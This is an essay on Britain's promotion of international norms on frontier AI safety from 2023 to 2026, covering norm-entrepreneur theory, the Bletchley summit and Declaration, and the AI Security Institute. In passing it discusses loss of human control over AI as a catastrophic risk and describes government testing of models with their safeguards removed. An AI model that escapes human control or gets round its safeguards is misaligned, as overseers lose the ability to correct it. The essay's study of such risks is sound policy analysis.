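# The United Kingdom as a promoter of international norms on frontier AI safety, 2023 to 2026

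## What it means for a state to promote a norm

Since 2023 the UK government has tried to persuade other states that the most advanced AI systems could cause harm on a very large scale, and that preventing such harm is partly a job for governments. In November 2023 it held an international summit on the subject at Bletchley Park. That month it also set up a public institute to test AI models, renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its third instrument, the International AI Safety Report, grew out of the summit and is a survey of the science by a large international panel.

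Observers disagree about how to assess Britain's campaign on AI safety. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, credits Britain with a leading role in both the politics and the science, and then describes a recent shift in British policy. Others attribute the campaign to a search for national advantage after Brexit, or object that its agenda was too narrow. Judging between these views requires some idea of what promoting a norm involves and what counts as success. International relations scholars have had a theory of norm promotion since the 1990s, though they based it on very different causes, such as votes for women and the ban on land mines.

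*Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, the British government's discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Because the threshold changes as models improve, a model that counted in 2023 need not count now. Catastrophic risk has no comparable definition. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the summit's non-binding statement, refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The term usually covers very large-scale harm, for instance through AI-assisted weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI systems.

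### Norms and norm entrepreneurs

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". "Appropriate" here means what a decent government (or soldier, or company) ought to do, and those who break a norm can expect disapproval.

Norms are hard to observe because many states break rules they accept and keep rules they care nothing about. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore look for the justifications states give. When the United States explained why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, it in effect conceded that a rule against mines existed, since otherwise it would have had nothing to explain.

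Norms also need a norm entrepreneur, a person or organisation that sets out to change what others regard as proper conduct. The standard example is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. Armies at the time treated captured medical staff as spoils of war. Dunant and his colleagues persuaded commanders to stop, which led to the first Geneva Convention.

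### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life cycle of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade states to adopt the norm. In the second, the cascade, states that have adopted it press others to follow, and adoption speeds up. By the third, internalisation, people have stopped arguing about the norm. For example, hardly anyone now debates whether medics deserve immunity in war.

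A norm entrepreneur's early work is largely framing, which means describing a familiar fact as a problem that somebody ought to fix. Campaigners against "female circumcision" made little progress under that name, because many societies approve of male circumcision. They made much more progress once they called the practice mutilation and presented it as a form of violence against women, which connected it to human rights norms that governments already accepted.

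Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisational platform. Some build one for the purpose, while others work from a standing body whose other business influences the norm. Much of a platform's influence comes from expertise. Finnemore and Sikkink cite a study of the clean-up of the Mediterranean in which ecologists prevailed partly by persuading governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists. AISI resembles these agencies in that it is a government body that hires AI researchers to test AI models.

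A norm's promoters also have to win over states. On the evidence Finnemore and Sikkink review, a norm rarely tips into a cascade before about a third of all states have adopted it. In 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls convention on women's rights, twenty states had accepted women's suffrage, roughly a third of those that existed at the time. Some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. The norm against land mines spread much faster. Sixty states backed a ban by May 1997, and by December, on Finnemore and Sikkink's count, 124 had joined the treaty. They offer the threshold as a tentative hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has explained why tipping happens.

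Which states adopt a norm also matters. A critical state is one without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. France and Britain could be critical to banning land mines because they produced them, while a country that neither made nor used mines could not. Moral stature can also make a state critical, as it did for South Africa under Nelson Mandela. Adoption need not be unanimous, and the mine ban spread even though the United States refused to join.

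Support for Britain's efforts looks thin when measured against one third of states. The United Nations has 193 members, and a third of that is about 64. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

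But counting states is probably the wrong measure for AI. Any state can deny women the vote or lay a mine, but very few have companies that can build a frontier model. Most of those companies are American or Chinese, which makes the United States and China critical states in the strict sense. Both agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, an outcome that the British Foreign Policy Group, in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), called unprecedented. The land mine case therefore offers Britain little reassurance, because that ban still covered a great many mines without American support, while an AI norm without it would miss most of the leading developers.

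After the tipping point, states adopt a norm for reasons that have less to do with the issue itself. They want legitimacy and acceptance, and their leaders want others to think well of them. A government may sign at this stage without any domestic campaign behind it. Some norms never get that far. Many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage also organised for temperance, which never reached a critical mass. Later scholars doubt that the sequence runs only one way. *The limits of state-led norm entrepreneurship* (Lawrinson, 2022) reviews research on norms that spread and then lost their hold, including a norm of aid effectiveness that states took up without changing their practice much.

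### Governments in the part

Dunant was a private citizen, and private campaigners usually need a government to listen to them. A government that takes up a cause itself already has diplomats, a budget and a seat in negotiations between states. Christine Ingebritsen, in *Norm Entrepreneurs* (2002), applied the idea to the Nordic countries, which deliberately promote norms on the environment, conflict resolution and aid. She described these countries as militarily weak and economically dependent, and argued in a later book, *Scandinavia in World Politics* (2006), that they have legitimacy and the right domestic politics instead of power.

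Britain, a nuclear power with a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, fits that picture badly. A closer precedent is Britain's own initiative to prevent sexual violence in conflict, launched in 2012 by the foreign secretary, William Hague, and the actor Angelina Jolie, then a UN special envoy on refugees. True and Davies (2017), in *Norm Entrepreneurship in Foreign Policy*, use the case to argue that powerful states can also be norm entrepreneurs, in their own way. The norm had been in the statute of the International Criminal Court for more than a decade, and Hague recast it as a matter of national interest and security. In a speech published as *2014 Hillary Clinton Prize for Women, Peace and Security* (2014), he called sexual violence a major factor in creating refugee flows and perpetuating conflict.

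Hague then put the Foreign Office to work on it, as Lawrinson details. Britain used its 2013 G8 presidency to get a declaration from the group. In June that year, Hague chaired the debate at which the Security Council unanimously adopted a resolution with 46 co-sponsors. A summit in 2014 drew 125 countries.

After Hague moved on, the initiative's budget fell from £15 million in 2014–15 to under £2 million by 2018–19, and its staff from 34 before the summit to 3 by 2020. The norm did not collapse, and Britain helped to secure a further Security Council resolution in 2019, but no other state took over the lead. *Ending Sexual Violence in Conflict* (2017), a research summary for the Global Observatory, stresses how closely Hague had tied the campaign to his own identity and office, which may be part of the reason. Lawrinson concludes that a norm that depends on one government remains exposed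 to that government's elections, reshuffles and budgets even after other states have endorsed it. This is probably the most useful finding in the literature for the AI case, since three prime ministers have overseen the policy since 2023.

The economist Mariana Mazzucato's better-known term "entrepreneurial state" describes a state that invests in risky innovation and so helps to create new industries. This has little to do with promoting norms, since a government could fund AI laboratories generously without persuading other governments to adopt a norm.

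### What Britain asked other states to accept

The British campaign bundled together three claims, and a government can accept one while rejecting another.

1. **Catastrophic risk from AI is a matter for governments**, and not only for companies and researchers. Ahead of the summit the British government published a paper on the risks that drew partly on intelligence assessments, as it announced in *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The countries that endorsed the Declaration, the UK government noted, included Brazil, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia.
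2. **Governments should test frontier models** themselves. AISI is the working example. By the time of the announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, it had two years of tests to draw on, in areas including cyber, chemistry and biology.
3. **States should share one scientific assessment.** The first full edition of the Report, which the government published as *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), was the work of 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

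A state could accept all of these norms and still let its companies build whatever they liked. The Declaration's signatories say that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and encourage them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. They set no limit on what anyone may build, whereas the norms against land mines and chemical weapons are prohibitions. Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish regulative norms, which constrain behaviour, from constitutive norms, which create new actors, interests or categories of action. The British norms are mostly constitutive, because they concern a new kind of public body and a new subject for diplomats. That may well be why so many governments could sign. It also means that even if Britain had fully succeeded, companies would still have set the pace of AI development. The Manchester Compact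 that Britain now proposes to the G20 would come closer to a limit, because it demands human control of AI systems.

An issue is on the agenda once ministers meet to discuss it, but a norm is established only when governments that depart from the standard feel they owe an explanation. In September 2026 President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). One social media post is thin evidence of a whole government's policy, but in it Trump denied that there was a rule, whereas the United States had asked for an exception to one when it made its case for mines in Korea.

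### Four tests, and the question of motive

Four questions follow for the British record.

- Did Britain frame the problem? The best evidence would be other governments describing advanced AI in British terms in documents that Britain had no hand in drafting.
- Did it build a platform, and could that platform outlast the minister who founded it?
- Did it bear costs for the cause? Money and staff count, and so does friction with allies or with AI companies. Speeches are cheap.
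- Did it change what others did? This is the hardest to show, because other governments were watching the same technology and might have acted anyway.

Hague's campaign meets the test for framing. Its platform was strong but weakened after he left, and Britain funded the campaign adequately for only a few years. Other states voted for resolutions and attended a summit, which is a real change, but none cared enough to take over the work.

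The list deliberately omits sincerity. Finnemore and Sikkink think that many norm entrepreneurs are hard to explain without empathy, altruism or belief in the idea, but that many also act on a redefined understanding of their interests. The Red Cross, for example, had to convince military leaders that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims. The entrepreneurs in the studies they review calculate carefully how to change what others want. Finnemore and Sikkink also argue that asking whether a state acted from principle or from interest often misses the point, because conforming to a norm can itself be self-interested.

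Even the Nordic states, usually held up as models of virtue, benefit from promoting norms. *Ideas and Norms in Swedish Peace Policy* (2013) examines norm entrepreneurship as a diplomatic strategy that gives small states more influence than their size would suggest. *Fantasy, Distinction, Shame*, a more recent study, describes the Nordic image as a "brand".

A state can be a norm entrepreneur even when it acts out of self-interest, but its motives are a clue to how long it will keep promoting the norm. A government that promotes a cause for prestige or investment has a reason to drop it once it can find these elsewhere. Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest that states insecure about their international standing embrace new norms most eagerly. They were writing about states that adopt norms rather than promote them, with Japan's policy on refugees as the example, but people understandably apply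 the idea to Britain after Brexit.

### From Sunak to Burnham

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister from 2022 to 2024, called the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 and founded AISI, and his government co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024. Keir Starmer's Labour government took office that July. The first full edition of the Report came out in January 2025. In February, Britain declined to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit and changed the "Safety" in AISI's name to "Security". Starmer resigned as Labour leader after heavy losses in the 2026 local elections and three days after Andy Burnham, the mayor of Greater Manchester, won a seat in Parliament (Irish Times, *After decade of chaos, UK's ruling Labour Party gambles on Andy Burnham*, 2026). Burnham succeeded him as prime minister on 20 July. In September, Burnham announced that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's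 G20 presidency in 2027 (diena.lt, a Lithuanian news site, *Andy Burnhamas*). On 30 November, he told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and set out the principles of the agreement he wants G20 leaders to reach in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027 (International Business Times UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*).

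## The Bletchley Park summit and the case for British leadership

In March 2023 the British government mentioned existential risk from AI only in passing. By 1 November it had brought the European Union and 27 other countries, including China and the United States, to agree in writing that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. Much of the case for British leadership rests on those seven months.

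### From a light touch to a summit

On 29 March the government published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), and invited comment on it. The UK Government (2023) summarised its aims as growth, investment and public trust. Existing regulators, from health to energy, would each oversee AI in their own sector, and Tech Monitor reported that the rules would cover the use of AI tools and not their development. The white paper gave existential risk as an example of the "high impact but low probability" risks that a central team would monitor. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge welcomed its inclusion.

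The AI white paper came out at an awkward time. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had just published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *The "Unicorn Kingdom's" AI White Paper* (Armstrong, Cella and Thomas, 2023) notes that the two documents appeared at almost the same time. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks, soon added his own warning.

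On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The three also agreed to work with a new government taskforce, the forerunner of AISI, which had an initial £100 million. Within days, more than 350 scientists and industry leaders signed a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 31 May, in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, Hayward (2023) contrasted this call with a government he described as "keenly light touch".

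A week later, on a trip to Washington to see President Biden, Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported that he also hoped for a global regulator based in Britain.

### What changed between March and June

The extinction statement is the most obvious reason for the UK's decision to host the summit, but it can't be the only one. The government cited the experts' warning in its announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and ITPro Today (2023) later described policymakers at the time as in "a state of panic". However, Sunak had already discussed existential threats with the company heads before the statement came out, and prime ministers do not usually decide in a week what they will announce on a visit to the White House.

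What the companies told Sunak in private probably mattered more. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) gave a version of this reason that October, saying that when so many of the biggest developers warn of these risks, leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously. There was also an opportunity to lead, because the G7 leaders had agreed in Hiroshima in May that they wanted a shared approach to AI, and a country willing to host a meeting could get ahead of the others. It is hard to tell from the public record how much each of these reasons influenced Sunak.

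The white paper also had a gap. It treated AI as something that a hospital or a bank uses, and gave each regulator its own sector. The scientists were worried about what a model might be able to do before any hospital or bank had bought it, and no regulator was responsible for that.

The government's view of regulation hardly changed, though. In October Sunak still said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. A summit and a testing institute allowed him to take the warnings seriously without changing his March policy. This suited him, and it also made the British position easy for other governments to adopt, since it required no legislation from them either.

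### Taking the case to other governments

In July James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, chaired the UN Security Council's first briefing on AI and international peace and security. As in Hague's campaign, the choice of forum was part of the argument, because a subject on the Security Council's agenda is by definition one for states. In August *UK to host world first summit on artificial intelligence safety in November* (2023) announced that the summit would be held at Bletchley Park. The site, where Alan Turing and his colleagues broke German codes during the Second World War, was a clever choice for branding. The deputy prime minister then made AI the theme of Britain's annual speech to the General Assembly (Dowden, 2023, *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly*).

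In the last week of October the government published its papers on the risks of advanced AI. In its response to the white paper consultation, it later claimed that no other government had formally published an assessment of the technology's capabilities and risks.

Sunak introduced these papers at the Royal Society on 26 October, and his speech is the fullest statement of the British argument. He listed dangers from chemical and biological weapons to cyberattacks and fraud, and ended with the "most unlikely but extreme" one, that humanity could lose control of AI completely. He told people not to lose sleep over this and conceded that some experts think it will never happen.

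He argued that the harm would be very serious if it came, however unlikely it was. He said the only people then testing the models were the companies that built them, which were competing to be quickest and should not be left to judge their own work. In his view, only governments could properly assess threats to national security, and only they had the legitimacy to keep people safe. He therefore proposed a public institute to test models (later AISI), an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and a first international statement on the nature of the risks.

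The argument is weakest where Sunak treated ignorance about AI as a reason both to build a testing institute at once and to put off rules. It isn't obvious why the same ignorance should justify acting quickly on one and waiting on the other. The best reply is that tests produce the knowledge that good rules would need, but this works only if the government eventually makes those rules.

### How the organisers designed the summit

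Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, opened formal preparations in early September, and two representatives of the prime minister, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, began talking to governments and companies. They had under two months, and several of their choices are easiest to understand given that deadline.

In its introduction to the summit, the British government limited the subject to two kinds of risk: misuse, as when a model helps someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control over advanced systems. It left bias, misinformation and mass automation to domestic policy and to bodies already working on them, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. Many civil society groups objected strongly to this narrow scope.

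The officials' defence was that no existing forum both dealt with frontier risks and included the right countries. The membership lists support the second point. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, counted nine countries at Bletchley that belonged to none of the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. The narrow subject probably helped to bring such a mixed group together, since governments that disagree about free speech, privacy and police use of AI can still agree that nobody should get help with a bioweapon.

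The organisers also kept the guest list short, planning for about 100 people to keep the discussion "small and focused". About 150 came, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Four official events beforehand, with the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK and the Alan Turing Institute, were meant to bring in the views of people outside the summit.

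Company heads sat with ministers, which is unusual for a diplomatic summit. Sunak needed them there because they owned the models that a testing institute would have to test. At the government's request, seven developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) published their safety policies on 27 October, before the summit began, alongside a British paper that described what good practice might look like. These policies may be the companies' most concrete public contribution to the summit.

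Officials had also settled the text of the Declaration in advance. The government announced the agreement on the first day, in *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), where Donelan called it a first step "as we begin 2 days of vitally important discussions". Settling the text early removed the risk of a public failure to agree, but it also meant that the discussions could not change the Declaration.

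The same press release announced that South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months and that France would hold the next full one a year later. The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?* reports that a government insider had told the Financial Times beforehand that naming the next host was one of four results the organisers wanted, along with AISI and an international research panel. Hague's campaign had never found a successor, but Britain had two lined up for the summit by around lunchtime on the first day.

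### China

In June Sunak had spoken of working with "likeminded allies", but by October he had invited China, against the wishes of some in his own party. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) recounts that Liz Truss, his predecessor, wrote to ask him to reconsider and to work with allies instead of "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy". An opinion piece in the South China Morning Post quoted her as adding that no reasonable person expected China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. Sunak replied that there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers.

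Sunak had the stronger argument. China is a critical state for any norm on frontier AI, and leaving it out would not have slowed Chinese AI at all. Truss's worry about broken promises would be a strong objection to a treaty, but it is a much weaker objection to a statement that contains hardly any promises. For the same reason, though, China gave up very little by agreeing to it.

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session on 1 November. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reported that his delegation wanted developing countries to have a greater say in AI governance, which was China's theme rather than Britain's. China agreed to the Declaration the same day.

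China's role on the second day is less clear. Reuters first reported that China's representatives had no part in the talks, but the Chinese ministry then said that Wu had attended a top-level ministerial meeting that day. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) explained why this was odd. Britain had not listed China among the "like-minded" participants, Wu was missing from the group photograph, and a British spokesperson refused to discuss individual countries. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, also place Wu in the closed meetings of government leaders.

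Several explanations circulated. Dowden had said the day before that some sessions were for like-minded countries and that it might not be appropriate for China to join them. Wu was also junior to the others present, who included the American vice president. China did not back the agreement on testing models that Sunak announced that afternoon, and the ministry declined to say why. China had therefore accepted the first of Britain's three claims, that catastrophic risk is a matter for governments, but did not join the agreement on the second, that governments should test the models.

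### Reading the Declaration

The British government cared most about the declaration's sentence on the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories gave no probability or date for this harm. In March the government had described existential risk as low probability, but that qualifier was gone by November. The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", so a government could agree to it without endorsing the scientists' statement of May.

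The harm may be "deliberate or unintentional", which covers both of the summit's subjects. The signatories described loss of control in softer language, as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also traced the danger to the "most significant capabilities" of the models, whereas in the white paper the government had asked regulators to look at how people use AI. If the danger comes from what a model can do, someone has to examine the model itself, preferably before release.

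British phrases also appear elsewhere in the declaration. Its definition of frontier AI is nearly word for word the one in the UK government's papers, and the signatories recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, which echoes the title of the March white paper. Other governments also had their concerns included. The opening paragraphs cover human rights, bias, privacy and the gap between rich and poor countries, which the organisers had not chosen as the summit's focus.

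The countries undertook to do the following:

- identify the risks that worry them all, and build a shared scientific understanding of these
- develop their own risk-based policies, which may differ from country to country
- support an international network of research on frontier AI safety
- keep talking, and meet again in 2024.

It is hard to see how a government could clearly break any of these undertakings except the one to meet again. The text sets no threshold, in computing power or dangerous capabilities, above which a model needs special treatment. It imposes no duty to test models, report accidents or pass laws, and it creates no monitoring body or penalties. It does not mention military AI. The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* called the result a "jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes", which is a harsh but not unfair description of the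 obligations.

The Declaration looks better as a first step in promoting a norm. Governments rarely bind themselves at their first meeting on a subject, and the text was valuable because states with little else in common had described the problem in the same words. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* likewise valued China's participation because it established a common language.

Accounts differ on how many countries took part. The official figure is 28 countries, including Britain, and the European Union, which matches the list in the UK government's text. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, said every nation represented had signed. Hall and Ray wrote of 27 countries, which would be right if they left out Britain. Scully (2023), in *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, told Parliament that "28 governments" had signed and that they represented a majority of the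 world's population and economy. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

### The second day's agreement, and the ideas put off

On 2 November a smaller group of governments and companies agreed on a voluntary plan for testing. The governments committed, "depending on their circumstances", to developing public testing and safety research. The companies agreed to support independent evaluation of the next versions of their models. Sunak called the plan a landmark and said AISI would be ready to assess the next generation of models before their release the following year.

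According to the chair's summary, some participants wanted much more. Several thought the voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Someone suggested that in certain circumstances governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, with "gates" to pass before deployment. Others wanted governments to test models early in training, or wanted AI in critical infrastructure to have an off-switch that could not fail. Participants also argued about open-source models, which anyone can download and no company can recall.

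The participants agreed to return to these ideas in Korea and France. The list deserves more attention than it got because it shows that people at Bletchley were already discussing a norm with real limits. The British government recorded the discussion but did not adopt the ideas.

### The case for British leadership

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and afterwards wrote probably the best defence of the summit, in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He argued that governments and companies had met early to discuss the dangers of AI, whereas nobody had held such a conversation about the internet in time. The internet's designers did not foresee that people would use it to do serious harm, and everyone now suffers cyberattacks and other abuse as a result.

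Martin also answered those who wanted a better summit, with a wider guest list or a tougher text. He argued that there would have been no summit if Sunak had not called it, as Britain had not bid against other countries to host it. Critics said that the United States had upstaged Britain by publishing its own AI policy that same week, but Martin thought this could equally be read as a smaller power forcing a superpower to hurry up. He added that further summits in 2024 would keep people working on the problem, because officials in governments and large companies work to deadlines.

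Others gave the summit credit on narrower grounds. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, one expert praised Britain for including China and creating a forum for broad engagement rather than copying the G7, and thought the consensus on security risks was probably the most important achievement. Frank called the summit a substantive contribution to global AI governance. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* was less enthusiastic, describing it as a "brief success" for Sunak that few voters would notice.

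Most of the ideas behind Britain's framing came from elsewhere. The extinction statement was the work of scientists and company executives. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, wrote that its staff had helped to sketch out an AI institute and had argued for an international expert panel and for testing models before release, though Carnegie had an interest in advertising its influence. Hall and Ray saw the influence of American technology companies in the shift towards catastrophic risk after the release of ChatGPT. Britain can still count as a norm entrepreneur, since a norm entrepreneur does not have to originate the norm it promotes.

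Hall and Ray made a more damaging criticism, suggesting that vague, long-term risks may unite 27 countries more easily than disputes over present harms. That would mean Britain succeeded largely by choosing an easy subject. The criticism has some merit, since the text required almost nothing of its signatories. But the subject had been just as easy for other governments, and none of them had assembled this group of countries to discuss it.

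The participants also agreed on less than the common text suggests. Martin, the summit's ablest defender, sorted the people at Bletchley into those who feared human extinction, optimists such as Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and "securo-pragmatists" like himself, who see a series of separate and manageable problems. He doubted the catastrophic risk that the summit was supposed to put on the agenda, and he did not want it to dominate policy. He recalled that governments had once worried about a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, while neglecting the ordinary software flaws that criminals and hostile states were exploiting every day.

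Britain's closest ally questioned what should count as "existential". In a speech at the American embassy in London on the first day of the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether a faulty algorithm that throws an old man off his health insurance is not "existential for him". She did not deny the larger risks. According to Frank, the delegates regarded current systems as fairly easy to control and saw no existential risk in them yet.

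Britain did well at framing the issue for a first attempt. Catastrophic risk had received only a passing mention in a domestic white paper, but the Declaration included a sentence on it that both the United States and China accepted. Because Britain drafted the text and hosted the meeting, however, the Declaration cannot show whether other governments would use such terms unprompted.

The platform is easier to judge, partly because Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) set some tests a week before the summit. It treated new international regulation as unlikely. The summit and AISI could succeed if they produced a shared understanding of the major risks, offered governments a way to close their gaps in knowledge, and started a process that gave due weight to countries with little AI of their own. It would also be a good sign if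 a comparable AI power agreed to host the next summit. Britain fully met the last of these tests, and commissioning the Report was a serious response to the gaps in knowledge. The record on countries with little AI was mixed. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had seats, but Hall and Ray judged non-governmental representation from the Global South "middling at best".

A week before the summit, the Institute for Government questioned whether Britain was trying to lead before it had fully worked out its own domestic position on AI. Frank doubted that Britain could diverge enough from the United States to act as an independent arbiter, since the two countries share security policy, research ties and a commercial interest in the leading companies. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reported that Washington would not cede much of a leadership role to Britain,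 and the US commerce secretary used the summit to announce an American AI safety institute.

The summit series had no secretariat, budget or founding treaty, so each host would decide what its summit was about, much as Britain had. France had reasons to choose a different focus. Mistral AI, a young French company, published its models openly, and open-source AI was a core part of the national strategy. At Bletchley, Frank had noticed general scepticism about openly released models, which nobody can withdraw once a dangerous capability is discovered.

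## The AI Safety Institute: what was built and what it did

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge of the British government's new AI taskforce in June 2023. At the time, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had paused his PhD to take the job. By 2026 the taskforce had become AISI, which DSIT (2026) told Parliament had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. AISI is probably the most solid product of the British campaign, but it has never had the power to stop a company from releasing a model.

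### From taskforce to institute

The government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* remarked on this "bevy of names" but noted that the purpose had stayed the same.

In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described itself as "a start-up inside government". It hired quickly and turned to outside organisations for what it lacked. ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, agreed to help assess risks, and the security firm Trail of Bits worked on cyberattack risks. The advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The taskforce's own director came directly from Sunak's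 private office. By the second report, according to Hogarth in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, the research team had tripled in size and the taskforce had 11 partner organisations.

Legally, however, the taskforce was an ordinary part of DSIT. The department's most senior official answered for its spending, ministers answered for it in Parliament, and the usual Treasury controls applied. Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Because the taskforce was part of a department, the government could set it up in weeks without legislation, but a later government could reorganise it just as easily. In July 2026 Burnham's government broke up DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

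The founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would test models, do research and share what it learned. It would not regulate anyone, take responsibility for decisions to release a model, or certify any system as safe. DSIT also warned that evaluations might miss some of what a model can do.

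### People and money

Hiring was the hardest part of building the institute. Computer Weekly reported in 2023 that the taskforce admitted it could not match AI companies on pay and would have to attract staff through its mission. AI researchers also expect to start work about a week after applying, which is much faster than the civil service normally recruits.

The law requires departments to fill posts through fair and open competition, but it lets the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, make exceptions where the needs of the service justify them. AISI asked for help in 2024. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution, a pilot of "Class Approvals". AISI could hire a small number of specialists without the usual competition, within agreed limits on the type of role and the method of selection. Candidates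 still sat several technical and behavioural interviews, and the Commission monitored the results. It later raised the number of exceptions DSIT could use and extended the approach to other organisations.

Pay at the AI Security Institute is also unusual. It advertised one research post outside the framework that sets pay for the government's digital staff. Below the senior leadership, salaries go up to £145,000, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026. The following month, the institute's *Chief Research Officer* advert offered £230,000 to £240,000, far more than the maximum of £162,500 offered to the head of the institute in its *Director AISI* advert. Many staff have still turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake to avoid a conflict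 of interest.

The institute reported in February 2024 that it had brought in 23 researchers since October, and by May it had more than 30. Over the next two years, its technical staff grew to more than 100.

In 2023 DSIT promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could still show a need for it. Before its move to the Cabinet Office, the AI Security Institute said it had a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to the government's supercomputers. The Indian Express put the government's total backing at £360 million and noted that the American equivalent would get about $10 million in 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that in October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, nearly two years' funding at the earlier rate.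 A separate £100 million was for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats.

AISI has kept its funding under three prime ministers from two parties, which is good evidence that it can survive its founder's departure. By contrast, Hague's campaign against sexual violence in conflict lost most of its budget within a few years after he left.

### How an evaluation works

Developers let AISI use models before their release under voluntary agreements. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* explains that for many tests AISI wants a model without the restrictions built into the public version, because it is testing what the model could do for someone who got past them. According to The Indian Express, developers do not tell AISI's researchers how they trained and built the top models. But AISI claims "privileged access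 to their development approaches", so the practice may differ between companies.

AISI tests models in four main areas. In cybersecurity, it began in 2023 by asking models questions in a chat window. It moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden data, and then to simulated attacks on whole networks.

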